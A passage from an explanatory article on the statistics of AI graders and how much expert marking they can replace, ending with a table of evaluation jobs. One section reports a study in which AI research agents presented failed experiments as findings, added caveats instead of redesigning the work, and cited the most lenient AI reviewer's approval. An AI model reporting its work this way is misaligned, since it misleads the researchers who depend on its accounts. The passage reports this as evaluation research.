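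For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the grader gives the wrong verdict on 100 answers. In the best case, the grader flags all 100 wrong answers and mistakenly flags 100 right ones. ρ² is then 0.44, and experts have to mark 44% fewer answers. In the worst case, the grader passes all 1,000 answers, including the 100 wrong ones, and saves the experts no marking, even though it still agrees with them 90% of the time.

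The proof rests on four assumptions:

- Every answer is either right or wrong, and the grader's verdict is too. For a grader that gives probabilities, the paper proves a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference.
- Experts mark a random sample of the answers.
- The estimate has to be unbiased, meaning correct on average over many samples.
- The grader is right at least half the time but no more often than the model, which usually means that judging an answer is about as hard as giving one.

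Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest share of expert work that could be removed on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations. With right-or-wrong verdicts, it was below half, often far below, except when leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of expert marks needed to a quarter, and one that makes a tenth as many could reduce it to a twentieth. Rubrics often make judging easier, because noticing that an answer mentions an ambulance takes less knowledge than deciding that the patient needs one. On PRBench, the best models earned about half of the points, and the grader was probably right much more often than that, so the theorem doesn't apply. But the grader's correlation with experts still limits the saving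 to about 36%, and professionals had to write the criteria first.

Skipping the correction is risky when models have similar scores. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader with 95% agreement could move a model's score by five points in either direction. In the worst case, its uncorrected scores can't reliably rank two models less than ten points apart. The top five models in OpenAI's table for HealthBench Professional were within seven points of each other.

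### Working with very few expert marks

In medicine and law, a developer may be able to afford only a few dozen expert marks. Several papers from 2026 examine how to use them well.

The simplest method may be nearly the best. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted answers by the grader's score, divided them into ten groups and had people mark the same share of each group. This prevents the sample from containing too many easy answers by chance, which is the problem that prediction-powered inference corrects afterwards. Adding that correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5%. People marked a quarter of the answers in these tests, which is far more than a few dozen.

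Liu and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, which uses a pilot sample to find where human verdicts vary most and then has people mark more answers there. A cautious version reduced the error for 17 of 19 systems on a test of whether cited evidence supports an answer, but it helped in only one of eight set-ups that compared people's preferences. On the evidence test, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94% of the time, so a developer who used them would report more certainty than the data justify.

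*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb based on simulations. Correction is worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4, and a grader below 0.2 is too poor to use. Arawjo's software does not calculate anything from fewer than 15 human marks. By these rules, GPT-5.2's chatbot preferences (0.13) would be too poor to use, and PRBench's grader (0.36) would fall just short of the 0.4 needed to make correction worthwhile.

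Arawjo warns above all against running statistical tests on a grader's raw scores. For numerical scores, and on several common measures of agreement, false findings were most likely when the grader's agreement with people was "almost perfect". If a grader has little random error but a small bias, its results are precise but wrong, and marking more material increases the precision without removing the bias. In one demonstration, a real grader with "substantial agreement" produced a highly statistically significant difference where none existed.

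The usual formula for confidence intervals also becomes unreliable when there are few marks. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) suggests methods based on the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data. After running simulations, Arawjo advised against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, so developers have no agreed method yet.

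Another approach estimates the true failure rate from the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Suppose a grader flags 20% of answers as failures, and the expert sample suggests it catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers. If x is the true failure rate, then 0.8x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.2, so x is about 14%.

But a sample of 50 answers might contain only seven failures. The estimate would be 21% if the grader happened to catch four of them and 13% if it caught six. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) steady the estimate by restricting both rates to a plausible range. This introduces a small bias, so the theorem about halving doesn't apply to their method. The mean squared error fell by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped answers by the grader's confidence.

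Experts also have to mark answers when a developer wants to know how reliable the grader is. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other language models to choose which answers the experts mark. Its program draws 20 random samples of answers and keeps the one on which the grader's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. Experts mark only that sample. This reduced the marks needed by 32.5% on average and saved up to $1,041.67 on a medical dataset. That would pay for about two hours of an oncologist's time at the highest rate the paper cites, $500 an hour.

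### Research that its own authors had to judge

In open-ended research, software can check much of the work without addressing the most important question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra money for computing. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' results.

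The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced every result. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. Both papers would therefore probably have passed a check of their numbers against the code.

The human authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their most promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, given up on them too early and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer objected that a few failed tests could not show that every method of that kind fails. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit by one page, which a page counter would have caught.

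AI reviewers found most of the same weaknesses but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and mentioned its verdict in their final reports. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, both bad, so they couldn't tell whether the tool recognised quality or rejected everything.

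Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but newer models may do better. The evidence on expert time is clearer. Reviewing took days, and only people who had already spent months on the question could do it in such depth.

### What happens to each of the four jobs

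The table compares each check with an expert who does everything by hand. "Moved here" means a job takes on some of the work the check saves elsewhere.

| Check | Set the standard | Apply it | Audit the checker | Decide disputed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference lookup | Untouched | Reduced, mostly clerical work | Moved here, but assistants can do it | Untouched |
| Recomputing statistics | Untouched | Removed for numbers the software can read | Moved here | Untouched |
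| Support and sub-claim checks | Untouched | Reduced, most of all within one patient's record | Moved here | Untouched |
| Expert-written rubric with a model grader | Moved here | Reduced, if many answers share a rubric | Moved here | Untouched |
| Model-written rubric | Reduced | Reduced | Moved here, because experts have to test the rubrics too | Untouched |
| Law written as code | Moved here, once for each version of the law | Removed for the calculation | Moved here | Untouched |
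| Consistency tests | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced, because no answer key is needed | Moved here, to find which answer is wrong |
| AI review of a research paper | Untouched | Reduced | Moved here | Moved here, to decide which faults are fatal |
| Grader corrected with an expert sample | Untouched | Reduced for averages, untouched for single answers | Reduced, by at most the squared correlation | Untouched |
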